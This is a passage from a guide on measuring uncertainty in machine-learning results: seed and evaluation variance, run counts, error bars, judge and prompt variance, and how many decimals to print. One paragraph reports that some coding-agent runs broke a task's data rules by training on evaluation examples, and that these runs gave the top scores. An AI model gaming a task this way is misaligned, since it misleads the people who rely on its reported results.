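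B's developers can follow most of this advice. They can give each run a new seed for initialization and data order, and a new random split of the labelled data into training and development sets. They cannot redraw the test set, because A scored 71.3% on those particular 1,000 questions. Resampling the test data gives a better estimate of how a method does on similar questions in general, but it requires rerunning every method in the table.

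The same paper simulated researchers who compare one run of each method and accept a gain only if it is as large as a typical published improvement. These simulated researchers accepted about 10% of the gains that were pure noise and missed about 75% of the worthwhile gains, defined as cases where the better method wins at least three runs in four.

### Evaluating the same model again

Evaluation-run variation, which needs no retraining, can be large when a language model takes a small test.

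Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine open models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, two of them very small: AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and AMC'23 has 40. The paper reports a "standard deviation" of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but that range is almost certainly a gap between high and low runs, so it should not be used to calculate sample sizes. If attempts are independent, the SD between runs cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, on 30 questions, and 7.9 points on 40. The paper's main results table, which covers ten evaluations per model, gives SDs on AIME'24 of at most 8.9 points, and mostly between 3 and 6.

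An SD of 5 points can still produce an apparent gain where there is none. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over their starting model. Over ten evaluations on AIME'24, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for the starting model, with an SD of 4.8, and 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% for the three Open-RS versions. Most other models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model also showed no significant gain. DeepScaleR was the exception, scoring 37.0% on AIME'24 and improving on other tests too. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations on tests this small.

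Agents take many steps, and two runs can diverge at each one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 issues, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the SD was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. If a report gives one run each, with 31% for an old agent and 33% for a new one, the new agent may therefore be no better.

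Much of this variation comes from issues that an agent solves on only some attempts. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the issues per attempt with the R2E-Gym agent program. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the issues at least once and only 15.5% all five times.

Half of these runs used temperature 0, which in theory makes the model always choose its most probable next word. In all six pairs, the SD at temperature 0 was at least as large as at the normal temperature, and in four it was larger. Results still vary at temperature 0 because the computer calculates the probabilities with rounded numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware, on how the work is divided among processors and on which other requests share the batch. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change the choice, and everything the model writes afterwards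 depends on that word.

In one example at temperature 0, two runs on the same issue were identical for 93 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Temperature 0 delayed such splits but did not prevent them. With DeepSWE-preview and the other agent program, the median point at which two runs first differed moved from the 5th token to the 56th.

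Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the quantity being measured. With that same pairing, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for stability may therefore get a score that is just as noisy and that measures the model at a setting nobody would use.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated a single task many more times. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the result was scored from 0 to 1 on one million flights the agents never saw. Three agents were each paired with two models, and each of the six pairings ran 52 times. The six averages lay within 0.0095 of each other, while the typical SD within one pairing was 0.0107. When two agents on the same model were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.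 The runs' seed numbers were only labels that no code read, and the hosts of the models could change the underlying software at any time.

Ten of the 312 repeated runs broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on examples meant for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. An average would have hidden this problem. The averages and SDs above exclude the ten runs. A set of only three runs would probably have included at most one of them, and that one would have looked like a breakthrough.

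### Which source is largest

Bhat and colleagues conclude that question sampling is the dominant source of uncertainty in benchmark scores, and they advise against using seed variation to judge whether two models differ. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that training variation was roughly twice as large as sampling error, so papers that give one score per configuration with a sampling error leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

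Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures of spread. Bhat and colleagues compare SDs of 0.09 to 0.42 points between runs with 95% margins of ±2.3 to ±7.6 points for question sampling. A 95% margin is about two standard errors, so the standard errors for question sampling are 1.2 to 3.9 points, still about 3.5 to 15 times the variation between runs. The Greek study's "twice" seems to come from comparing the full 7.7-point range of three runs with a sampling margin of ±3.4. If that is also a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 and the training SD of 4.4 is about two and a half times as large.

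The conversion halves the ratio that Bhat and colleagues found and slightly raises the one in the Greek study. Question sampling is still the larger source of variation in the first study and training is still the larger source in the second, so the difference must come from the experiments. Bhat and colleagues evaluated finished models, so their design could not reveal training variation. They also used temperature 0 and switched off the models' written reasoning, which left little variation between runs. Some of their question sets were small, such as the 163 items for checking whether an event had happened. For somebody choosing between finished models for a new set of cameras, the choice of test items is the main uncertainty.

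The Greek study compared training recipes, and its seeds changed the starting point of training and the data order. Three runs scored 76.2%, 76.4% and 68.7%. The third model failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of the questions, against 10% and 3% for the other two. This looks more like an occasional training failure than ordinary scatter, and three runs are too few to estimate how often it happens. The 95% interval for the SD is 2.3 to 27.7 points, which is entirely above the sampling error of 1.7, but the calculation assumes a normal distribution, which these three scores hardly suggest.

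Question sampling also adds less noise to recipe comparisons than the margins of error imply, since models from both recipes answer the same questions and a hard set lowers both scores. Paired tests make use of this, but random variation between training runs does not cancel in the same way.

The balance between sampling error and variation between runs can shift further in either direction. In the flight-delay study, a test set of a million flights made the sampling error about 0.0005, a twentieth of the SD between runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the two are close to equal. For DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% on 500 issues, √(p(1−p)/N) gives 2.1 points, which for a single run includes both the randomness of the attempt and the choice of issues. The measured SD between runs was 1.5 points. Since variances add, the choice of issues accounts for about √(2.1² − 1.5²) ≈ 1.5 points.

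Suppose a team trains $n$ models with one recipe and evaluates each of them $m$ times. The variance of the average score, as an estimate for new questions, is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n\,m} + \sigma_Q^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the SD from training, $\sigma_E$ the SD from evaluation runs and $\sigma_Q$ the question-sampling error. Extra evaluations reduce only the middle term, extra trainings reduce the first two, and only more questions reduce the third. For B, the first two terms together are 0.32² and the third is 1.4², so the total uncertainty is about 1.44 points. Training B 17 times instead of five would lower it to 1.41. More seeds do little to show how B would perform on new questions. They do help to establish whether B beats A on these 1,000.

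### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose you run each of two methods $n$ times, and the scores of either method have an SD of $\sigma$ across runs. Each mean has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

At the usual significance level of $\alpha = 5\%$, researchers count a difference as real only if it exceeds $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ of these standard errors. Two equally good methods would differ by that much in only one comparison out of twenty.

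The observed difference also scatters around the true gap, $\Delta$. If the true gap were exactly at the threshold, the experiment would miss it half of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, which statisticians call a *power* of 80%, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. This second value is $z_\beta$, where $\beta$ is the 20% chance of missing the gap. Together,

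$$\Delta \ge (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With 1.96 and 0.84, the constant $2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2$ is 15.7. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka round it to 16, which gives $16(\text{SD}/\text{gap})^2$.

For B, the formula gives 15.7 × 0.72² / 0.7², or 16.6, which rounds up to 17 runs of each method. B has five runs and A has one. The next table compares this with other cases at the same significance level and power. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the SWE-bench Verified counts from the lowest, median and highest SDs in their experiments.

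| Comparison | SD of a single run (points) | Gap to detect (points) | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.72 | 0.7 | 17 |
| Agents on SWE-bench Verified, median SD | 1.5 | 2 | 9 |
| The same | 1.5 | 1 | 36 |
| The same, lowest SD | 0.7 | 1 | 8 |
| The same, highest SD | 1.8 | 1 | 51 |
| Any method with an SD of 5 | 5 | 2 | 99 |

Halving the gap or doubling the SD quadruples the number of runs needed. The last row describes a 30-question mathematics test fairly well. Evaluating a finished model 99 times on 30 questions is practical, because it takes fewer than 3,000 answers, but training a model 99 times usually isn't. At 90% power, the Greek study needed about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. Its team didn't have the resources for either. In the flight-delay study, telling two agents apart on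 the same model would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each.

The number of runs needed depends on the SD, which a handful of runs estimates poorly. From B's five scores, the 95% interval for the true SD is 0.43 to 2.08, which corresponds to a range of 7 to 139 runs per method. B's developers should treat 17 as a rough guide and recalculate after the first ten or so runs. The formula also assumes that the SD is known. A t-test accounts for the SD being estimated, and needs about one more run per method.

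The gap used in the formula is also a choice. B's 0.7 is the observed gap, and gaps that researchers pick because they look interesting tend to be larger than the true ones. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. If nobody would switch from A to B for less than two points, three runs of each are enough by the formula, provided the SD of 0.72 is about right.

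These run counts apply to both methods. If A has only its single published run, more runs of B soon stop helping. Even if we knew B's mean exactly, A's spread of about 0.72 would remain, and the smallest gap the comparison could detect with 80% power would be about 2.0 points. This assumes that A varies as much as B, which we can't confirm from one published score.

### When one run is all the budget allows

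Many teams can train their full-size model only once. They should fix the seed before seeing any scores and state that the result comes from a single run. Rerunning after a disappointing score and reporting the better of two runs brings back the selection effect.

They can still roughly estimate the noise by training a smaller or shorter version of the same model several times and using its SD, or by taking an SD from a published study with a similar model and task. Either SD is an assumption about the full-size model, and they should say so in the paper. With one run of each method, the formula gives a smallest detectable gap of about four SDs. At B's SD that is 2.9 points, so a single-run lead of one point would be a reason to run more experiments but a poor basis for a claim.

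Evaluation usually takes far less compute than training, so a team with one trained model can still evaluate it ten times and report the mean. It can also estimate the question-sampling error from a single set of answers. Bhat and colleagues did this by drawing 10,000 random sets of questions from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and calculating the score on each. Neither figure includes training variation, but a reader who sees a small error bar may assume that it does unless the paper says otherwise.

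A team that trains many variants once each has more replication than it may realize. To compare two designs for the last layer of their network, Reimers and Gurevych trained 232 named-entity configurations with each, and one design did better in 90.5% of them. They didn't need to repeat any configuration, because the effects of individual seeds averaged out over the 232 pairs. In the Greek study, the differences between single runs did not exceed the measured noise. The only effect on accuracy that did was a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, which was estimated from 15 separately trained models.

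The Greek team recommends repeating one configuration with a new seed before comparing configurations, so that the SD can be used to decide which comparisons are worth running. The team measured its own seed variation late, after several weeks of building new training data to fix what it thought was a weakness in the old data. The result invalidated five conclusions the team had already written down.

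## What to print after the plus-minus sign

B's developers have five scores with a mean of 72.0 and have to show how uncertain that mean is. Most authors put a second number after a plus-minus sign, but "72.0 ± x" has no fixed meaning. *Error bars*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, covers several different "standard deviations" that students might see in print. For B's results, x has six common interpretations, with values from 0.32 to 2.8.

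| What x is | Calculation | Value (points) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE of the mean | 0.725 / √5 | 0.32 | How far is the mean of these five runs likely to be from the mean of very many runs? |
| Population SD | √(2.10 / 5) | 0.65 | How spread out were these particular five runs? |
| Sample SD | √(2.10 / 4) | 0.72 | How far does a single run of this recipe typically fall from the mean? |
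| 95% t-interval for the mean | 2.776 × 0.324 | 0.90 (71.1 to 72.9) | Which long-run means on these 1,000 questions fit the five runs? |
| Question-sampling SE | √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) | 1.42 | How far might the score move on 1,000 other questions of the same kind? |
| 95% interval for question sampling | 1.96 × 1.42 | 2.8 (69.2 to 74.8) | Which accuracies on all such questions fit the score? |

Many readers check whether the older score falls inside the new method's error bar, which is a poor test because it ignores the older score's own uncertainty. The result also depends on which statistic B's developers print. A's 71.3 is inside the bar if they print the sample SD (lower end 71.28), but outside if they print the population SD (71.35) or the SE (71.68).

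The choice matters less when the gap between methods is large. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, report a clustering score of 0.781 ± 0.049 with one component of their model and 0.063 ± 0.059 without it. The two scores are far apart under any of the readings above.

Readers also need to know which runs x describes. *Projected Distillation* (2026), on training language models to solve hard mathematics problems, prints the SE over three training seeds in some tables and the SE over repeated evaluations of one trained model in others, and labels each. On a 500-problem test, models trained with three different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8%, which gives an SE of 13.7 points. Evaluating one trained model repeatedly typically gave ±0.6 on the larger tests. An evaluation with no randomness returns the same score every time, so its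 SD is zero however uncertain the score is.

### Dividing by n or by n − 1

The sample SD is larger than the population SD by a factor of √(n/(n−1)), which is 1.05 for ten runs, 1.12 for five and 1.22 for three. If B's developers had stopped after their first three runs (71.2, 72.9 and 71.8), they could have printed either a sample SD of 0.86 or a population SD of 0.70.

Dividing by n in the standard deviation is right if only the runs in hand matter. Seeds are a sample from all the seeds the developers could have used, so n−1 is the usual choice for training runs. Authors often just use their software's default, which is n for the standard-deviation function in the Python library NumPy and n−1 for the one in pandas, another Python library.

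Even the sample SD tends to be too low when there are few runs. For normally distributed scores, the average sample SD from three runs is about 89% of the true value, and the average population SD is about 72%. A reader can convert between the two if the paper gives the divisor and the number of runs.

### Intervals from a few runs

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the mean of $n$ runs with normally distributed scores, it is

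$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ would be 1.96 if the true SD were known. A few runs estimate the SD only roughly, so the multiplier rises to 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three. The SE also grows as the number of runs falls. The next table shows the combined effect when the sample SD stays at B's 0.72.

| Runs | Multiplier | 95% interval for the mean (points) |
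|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±6.5 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±1.8 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±0.90 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±0.52 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±0.34 |

These intervals are for the mean of many runs. The interval for one more run of B is wider, ±2.2 points, because a single run's scatter adds to the uncertainty of the mean.

An SD from two runs is almost meaningless. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trains a classifier on growing shares of a dataset and counts a gain as real if it exceeds two seed SDs. Going from 50% to 75% of the data raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which counted as real because the SD from two seeds was 0.73. But two scores with an SD of 0.73 are compatible with a true SD anywhere from 0.3 to 23 points. The paper also prints the seed SD next to the question-sampling SE of a single run on its 1,065 test items. These were 0.73 and 1.10 at 50% of the data, and 1.59 and 1.23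 at 20%, so neither could have replaced the other.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

A symmetric interval can include impossible scores. The three training seeds in *Projected Distillation* have a mean of 58.3% and a t-interval of ±58.9 points, or −0.7% to 117%. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, which can take any value, but accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%. The seeds' scores, two good and one very bad, don't look normally distributed either.

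The same problem affects single scores on small tests. A model that gets 39 of 40 questions right scores 97.5%. The usual question-sampling interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, runs from 92.7% to 102.3%. A *Wilson interval* avoids this. It consists of every true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of the observed one. With $z = 1.96$, it is

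$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/N}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}\right).$$

For 39 out of 40, this gives 87.1% to 99.6%. Most of that interval lies below the observed 97.5%, as it should when the score is so close to 100%. For B's 720 out of 1,000, it gives 69.1% to 74.7%, almost the same as the symmetric interval, so the choice of method matters mainly for small tests and extreme scores.

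At exactly 0% or 100%, the symmetric interval has no width. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) ran learning algorithms on simulated games with 50 seeds per setting and recorded whether each run converged. In 47 of 56 settings the SD was zero, because every seed converged or every seed failed. Even then, the next run could still turn out differently, and the Wilson interval for 50 successes out of 50 is 92.9% to 100%.

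### Listing the runs, giving a range, or resampling

With five runs or fewer, the simplest solution is to print them all. "72.0 (71.2, 71.5, 71.8, 72.6, 72.9)" takes little more space than "72.0 ± 0.72", and readers can use it to calculate every quantity in this section's first table except those that also need the number of questions. A list also makes a failed run visible, so a reader who sees 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 will not take their mean, 58.3, as a typical result.

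The minimum and maximum are a reasonable substitute when a table has many cells, as long as the number of runs is printed beside them. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of measurements from training runs, had two seeds for its image models and printed the range of their results instead of a standard error.

A *bootstrap interval* is the middle 95% of the scores computed on many resamples of the data, drawn with replacement. It needs no formula for the standard error, which is useful for metrics such as F1. It works well on 1,000 questions but poorly on five runs. Across all 3,125 possible ordered resamples of B's five scores, the middle 95% of the means runs from 71.4 to 72.6, compared with a t-interval of 71.1 to 72.9. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because resampling treats the five runs as all the possible runs.

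Authors who use the bootstrap also have to say what they resampled. *GlucoPRISM* (Dukre, Mohammad et al., 2026) tests whether removing part of a glucose-monitoring model improves its predictions for other groups of patients. It reports an average gain of 0.17 points across eight combinations of patient group and prediction task, with a 95% interval of −0.72 to 1.01, and specifies that the bootstrap resampled both the combinations and the seeds. Resampling only the seeds would have left out any variation between combinations.

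### Averages over several datasets

Many tables end with an average over datasets, and its plus-minus figure is easy to get wrong. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues, 2026) adapted an image-recognition model to seven datasets with three seeds each. These are the results for one version of the method, with 16 training images per class.

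| Dataset | Mean accuracy (%) | SD over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 91.94 | 0.06 |
| DTD | 63.20 | 0.75 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 27.92 | 0.62 |
| Food101 | 77.32 | 0.34 |
| Oxford Flowers | 92.39 | 0.43 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.48 | 0.88 |
| UCF101 | 75.35 | 0.94 |
| Average | 73.66 | ? |

The right procedure is to average over the seven datasets within each seed and then take the SD of the three averages. If the seed noise on each dataset is independent, that SD is about √(0.06² + 0.75² + … + 0.94²) / 7, or 0.24 points. It is a mistake to put all 21 scores into one list and calculate their SD. That gives 21.5 points, about 90 times as much, nearly all of it because aircraft models are much harder to recognize than flowers, not because of differences between seeds.

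An error this large can hide a real gain. With one training image per class, the same version of the method beat a rival with almost the same number of trainable parameters by 1.99 points on average. The pooled SD for that setting is 22.7 points, but the SD of the seven-dataset average is only about 0.6. Tonoy and colleagues warn that some of their saved summaries contain pooled SDs, so they leave the plus-minus figure off the average rows of one table.

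Copying a typical SD from the individual datasets would be a smaller mistake. It would usually overstate the spread of the average, because independent noise partly cancels. In *PRISM* (2026), a paper on designing teams of AI agents, the SD over three training runs was as high as 1.94 points on a single benchmark but at most 0.20 on the average over all benchmarks.

### What NeurIPS asks authors to declare

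NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist at the end of every paper and rejects submissions without one before review. Item 7 of the 2026 version is about statistical significance. It asks whether the paper has suitable, correctly defined error bars or other information of that kind, at least for the experiments behind its main claims. The guidelines tell authors to:

- state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as initialization or the split between training and test data;
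- explain the calculation, for example a formula, a library function or a bootstrap;
- give the assumptions, such as normally distributed errors;
- make clear whether the bar is an SD or an SE of the mean;
- say so if the bar is one sigma, meaning a single SD or SE;
- avoid symmetric bars that reach impossible values, such as negative error rates.

Under the checklist, authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the cost of extra runs, and this is generally not grounds for rejection. They must therefore disclose how they handled uncertainty, but they don't have to measure it.

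The guidelines also recommend a two-sigma bar over a claimed 96% interval when nobody has checked that the errors are normal. But even with normal scores, 96% is too high when there are few runs. The mean plus or minus two SEs contains the true mean only 88% of the time with five runs and 82% with three.

A caption for B that covers the list could read: "Mean ± sample SD over five training seeds, each model evaluated once on 1,000 questions. The 95% t-interval for the mean, 71.1 to 72.9, assumes normally distributed scores. Question-sampling SE: 1.4 points." *ZeroMAG* (2026), on models that interpret brain signals, similarly labels its error bars as SDs over five seeds, not standard errors or confidence intervals. It prints average gains without error bars because the SD of the difference between two methods depends on how their scores vary together as well as on their individual SDs.

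### Why intervals miss prompt and judge choices

Every interpretation of x so far has treated the evaluation as fixed. But researchers also choose the prompt wording, the temperature and, for open-ended answers, the *judge* that grades them, often another language model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines how ignoring these choices affects confidence intervals.

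The paper simulates six ways of calculating a 95% interval, labelled A to F, and measures their *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Scenario A is the textbook interval, ±1.96 × SD / √N for N questions. Scenarios B to F add more and more of the variation from the other choices, and the last three give practically the same coverage. Coverage in scenario A gets worse as the number of questions grows. The main terms in the variance of an average score show why:

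$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\dots$$

Here $V$ is the number of prompt wordings and $M$ the number of judges. Adding questions shrinks only the first term. With one prompt and one judge, the other two terms stay at full size, so the interval narrows around the score that particular prompt and judge produce.

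In Messing's test on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, which implies an SD of roughly 0.7 points. Suppose B's score varies as much with the prompt and its developers used only one wording.

| Questions | Textbook SE | SE including prompt choice | Real coverage of the textbook 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 1.58 | 92% |
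| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 30% |

Ignoring the prompt's effect does little harm with 1,000 questions, but with 100,000 the textbook interval is very narrow and usually wrong. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three AI judges each graded the same pairs of answers using five prompt wordings. Textbook intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs but only 78% coverage with 2,000.

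Whether this is an error depends on what the paper claims. The "true value" in the Arena simulation is the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. If a paper claims only that a model scores 72% with one particular prompt and judge, the textbook interval is right, but most readers take a score to mean more than that. Messing's corrected intervals are too wide when the panel of judges is fixed, because they also allow for judges and temperatures outside the panel. In that case they contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

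The largest source of variance differs from task to task. On a safety benchmark with three AI judges, differences between judges and their interactions with questions and prompts made up 73% of the variance. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the SE by 49% but took nine times as many model calls. On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of judges, the questions made up about 80% of the variance and the prompts only 2.7%. The 2.7% excludes a fifth prompt, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and so caused many answers to be cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

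Some published intervals are even narrower than the textbook one because they include only the variation between reruns on the same questions. OpenAI uses this method in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and notes that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents, also uses it, and the intervals of neighbouring models on its leaderboard don't overlap in 4 of 16 pairs. When Messing added the variation between *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs.

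### When AI judges disagree

Averaging over more questions also cannot remove disagreement between judges about which systems are better. A judge who is equally harsh on every system does not affect the comparison, but if one judge prefers system A's style and another prefers B's, the result depends on which judge the researchers picked. Using more judges reduces the variance from this disagreement.

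Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect using 350,000 judgments, most of them by nine AI judges scoring answers from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, they had to differ by 0.54. Even with unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference would have been between 0.40 and 1.09 points across the study's four question sets.

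Published gains are often smaller than the floors. Anand converted 60 gains from other papers to the same scale and found a median of 0.28 points. Most came from benchmarks with their own questions and scoring rules, so the floors may not apply to them. The floors are more likely to apply to the 17 gains on MT-Bench, all of which were below the 0.54 floor.

The height of the floor depends on the judges and the grading method. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and a panel of six current models was considerably more reliable. Asking the judge to pick the better of two answers helped even more. The judges then agreed so closely about the systems that one judge was enough, although this test covered only 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Running every comparison in both orders can cancel this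 bias, but only 16% of the papers in Anand's audit of AI-judged comparisons controlled the order. Between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty.

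## How many decimals to print, and how to round

B's five runs gave 3,600 correct answers out of 5,000. A program can print that percentage as 72, 72.0 or 72.0000, depending on a formatting setting that authors often leave at its default. There are better ways to choose the number of decimals, and most of them lead to one decimal for a score like B's.

### Two limits on useful digits

A percentage score on $n$ questions changes in steps of $100/n$ points. For one run of B the step is 0.1, so the second decimal is always zero. The mean of five runs changes in steps of 0.02, so its second decimal can be nonzero. On a 30-question mathematics test the step is 3.3 points, and a model with 11 right answers scores 36.666…%. The extra digits come from dividing by 30, and "11/30" is shorter and also shows how many questions the test had.

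Uncertainty is the other limit on how many decimals to print. B's mean has a standard error of 0.32 points across seeds and 1.42 points from question sampling, so a digit worth 0.01 points describes little beyond B's five runs. *Overaccuracy and false precision* (2015) uses *false precision* for digits finer than the measuring instrument can resolve, and *overaccuracy* for digits that suggest more certainty about the true proportion than the data allow.

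For accuracy scores, uncertainty nearly always limits the number of useful decimals more than the step between possible scores does. At 72% accuracy on $n$ questions, the question-sampling error is about $45/\sqrt{n}$ points, which exceeds the step of $100/n$ points on any test with at least five questions. On 1,000 questions, the error is about 1.4 points, 14 times the 0.1-point step.

### A rule based on the standard error

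Astier and Wolak (2024), in *Credible Numbers*, turned the second limit into a formula for the tables in economics papers. They give each digit a rank, which is the power of ten it stands for: 1 for tens, 0 for units, −1 for tenths. A digit of rank $i$ is significant if the data rule out a true value $10^i$ or more away from the estimate. To check this they run two tests, one for a true value too far below and one for a true value too far above, each at level $\alpha$. If the estimate is normally distributed, both tests succeed exactly when

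$$10^i \ge t \times \text{SE},$$

where $t$ is the value that a t-distribution exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The last significant digit has the smallest rank that satisfies this,

$$i^* = \lceil \log_{10}(t \times \text{SE}) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The strict version of the rule prints nothing beyond that digit, while the relaxed version prints one more digit, rounded. Astier and Wolak recommend the relaxed version because the strict one can hide real effects. In their simulated example, a coefficient of 0.713 with a standard error of 0.366 becomes 0 under the strict rule and 0.7 under the relaxed one.

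At $\alpha = 0.1$, B's two standard errors give different answers.

| Uncertainty | SE (points) | $t$ | $t \times$ SE | Rank $i^*$ | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seeds (five runs) | 0.32 | 1.53 | 0.50 | 0 (units) | 72 | 72.0 |
| Question sampling | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.82 | 1 (tens) | 70 | 72 |

The strict "70" is also ambiguous, because a reader can't tell whether the zero is a measured digit or a placeholder. Astier and Wolak note that only scientific notation, here 7 × 10¹, would make this clear.

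The seed row applies to comparisons between methods on these 1,000 questions, so "72.0" is right there. The data support only "72" as a claim about new questions. Most results tables are meant to compare methods, which favours the extra decimal.

A significant digit can still be wrong. For example, a true mean of 71.6 is within one point of 72.0, but its units digit is 1, not 2. The significance level is also lenient, since $\alpha = 0.1$ in each direction gives an 80% interval. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the seed row would have $t \times \text{SE} = 1.21$, just over the threshold, so the relaxed rule would drop the decimal.

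The same formula gives the number of questions a test needs to justify printing a given number of decimals, considering only the variance from question sampling. The numbers below are for the relaxed rule at 72% accuracy and $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Questions in the test | Digits supported |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 34 | Tens only |
| 34 to about 3,300 | Whole points |
| About 3,300 to 331,000 | One decimal |
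| More than 331,000 | Two decimals |

The thresholds fall as accuracy rises. At 90% accuracy, printing one decimal needs about 1,500 questions. For the smallest tests, the rule would round scores to the nearest ten points, which would make a table useless. Printing the counts of correct answers avoids this.

### How many digits authors print

Astier and Wolak applied their rule to more than 90,000 coefficient estimates, with their standard errors, from every regular issue of the *American Economic Review* between 2000 and 2022. Authors printed 58% of the estimates with three decimals and 23% with two. Over 60% of the printed digits were not significant at $\alpha = 0.1$, and even the relaxed rule would have removed more than a third of all printed digits. Only about 1% of the estimates should have had more digits. The true excess is probably a little larger. The published tables didn't always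 give the sample size, so Astier and Wolak assumed large samples, which makes more digits count as significant.

This evidence is about economics, not machine learning. Both fields have a habit of reporting whatever the software prints, but a regression coefficient differs from an accuracy on a fixed test. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for machine-learning papers. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, wrote a protocol for checking the printed scores in 200 articles but left the audit to future work.

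*Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (Yuan and Zobel, 2025) provides the closest evidence, comparing the usual number of digits with measured noise. Yuan and Zobel observe that papers in their field typically give scores to three or four decimals on a scale from 0 to 1, or one or two decimals in percent. They trained nine kinds of model on up to three text-classification tasks, with 100 seeds each. Simple statistical models hardly varied. For transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, the SD of the F1-score exceeded 0.075 in 8 of the 11 combinations of model and task in their results tables (the abstract has 9). Yet papers they had consulted claimed that one transformer beat another by 0.0173, 0.0132 or 0.008. Yuan and Zobel did not name those papers because the practice is so widespread.

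On their sentiment task, BERT had a mean F1 of 0.83 and an SD of 0.11. For a single training run with that spread, the relaxed rule allows one decimal ("0.8"). T5 varied least among the transformers, with an SD of 0.020 on a question-answering task, which allows two decimals, one or two fewer than usual.

These spreads are probably larger than a well-tuned recipe would produce. Yuan and Zobel deliberately did little tuning, and some of their training runs appear to have failed. One RoBERTa model in the fake-news task had a recall of exactly 0.50, with no spread when they resampled the test items, as if it had assigned one of the two labels to every claim. Careful developers would catch such a run. But even if the spread were a fifth as large, the four-decimal comparisons would remain doubtful, since an SD of 0.02 is larger than all three claimed gains.

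### Rules from physics and engineering

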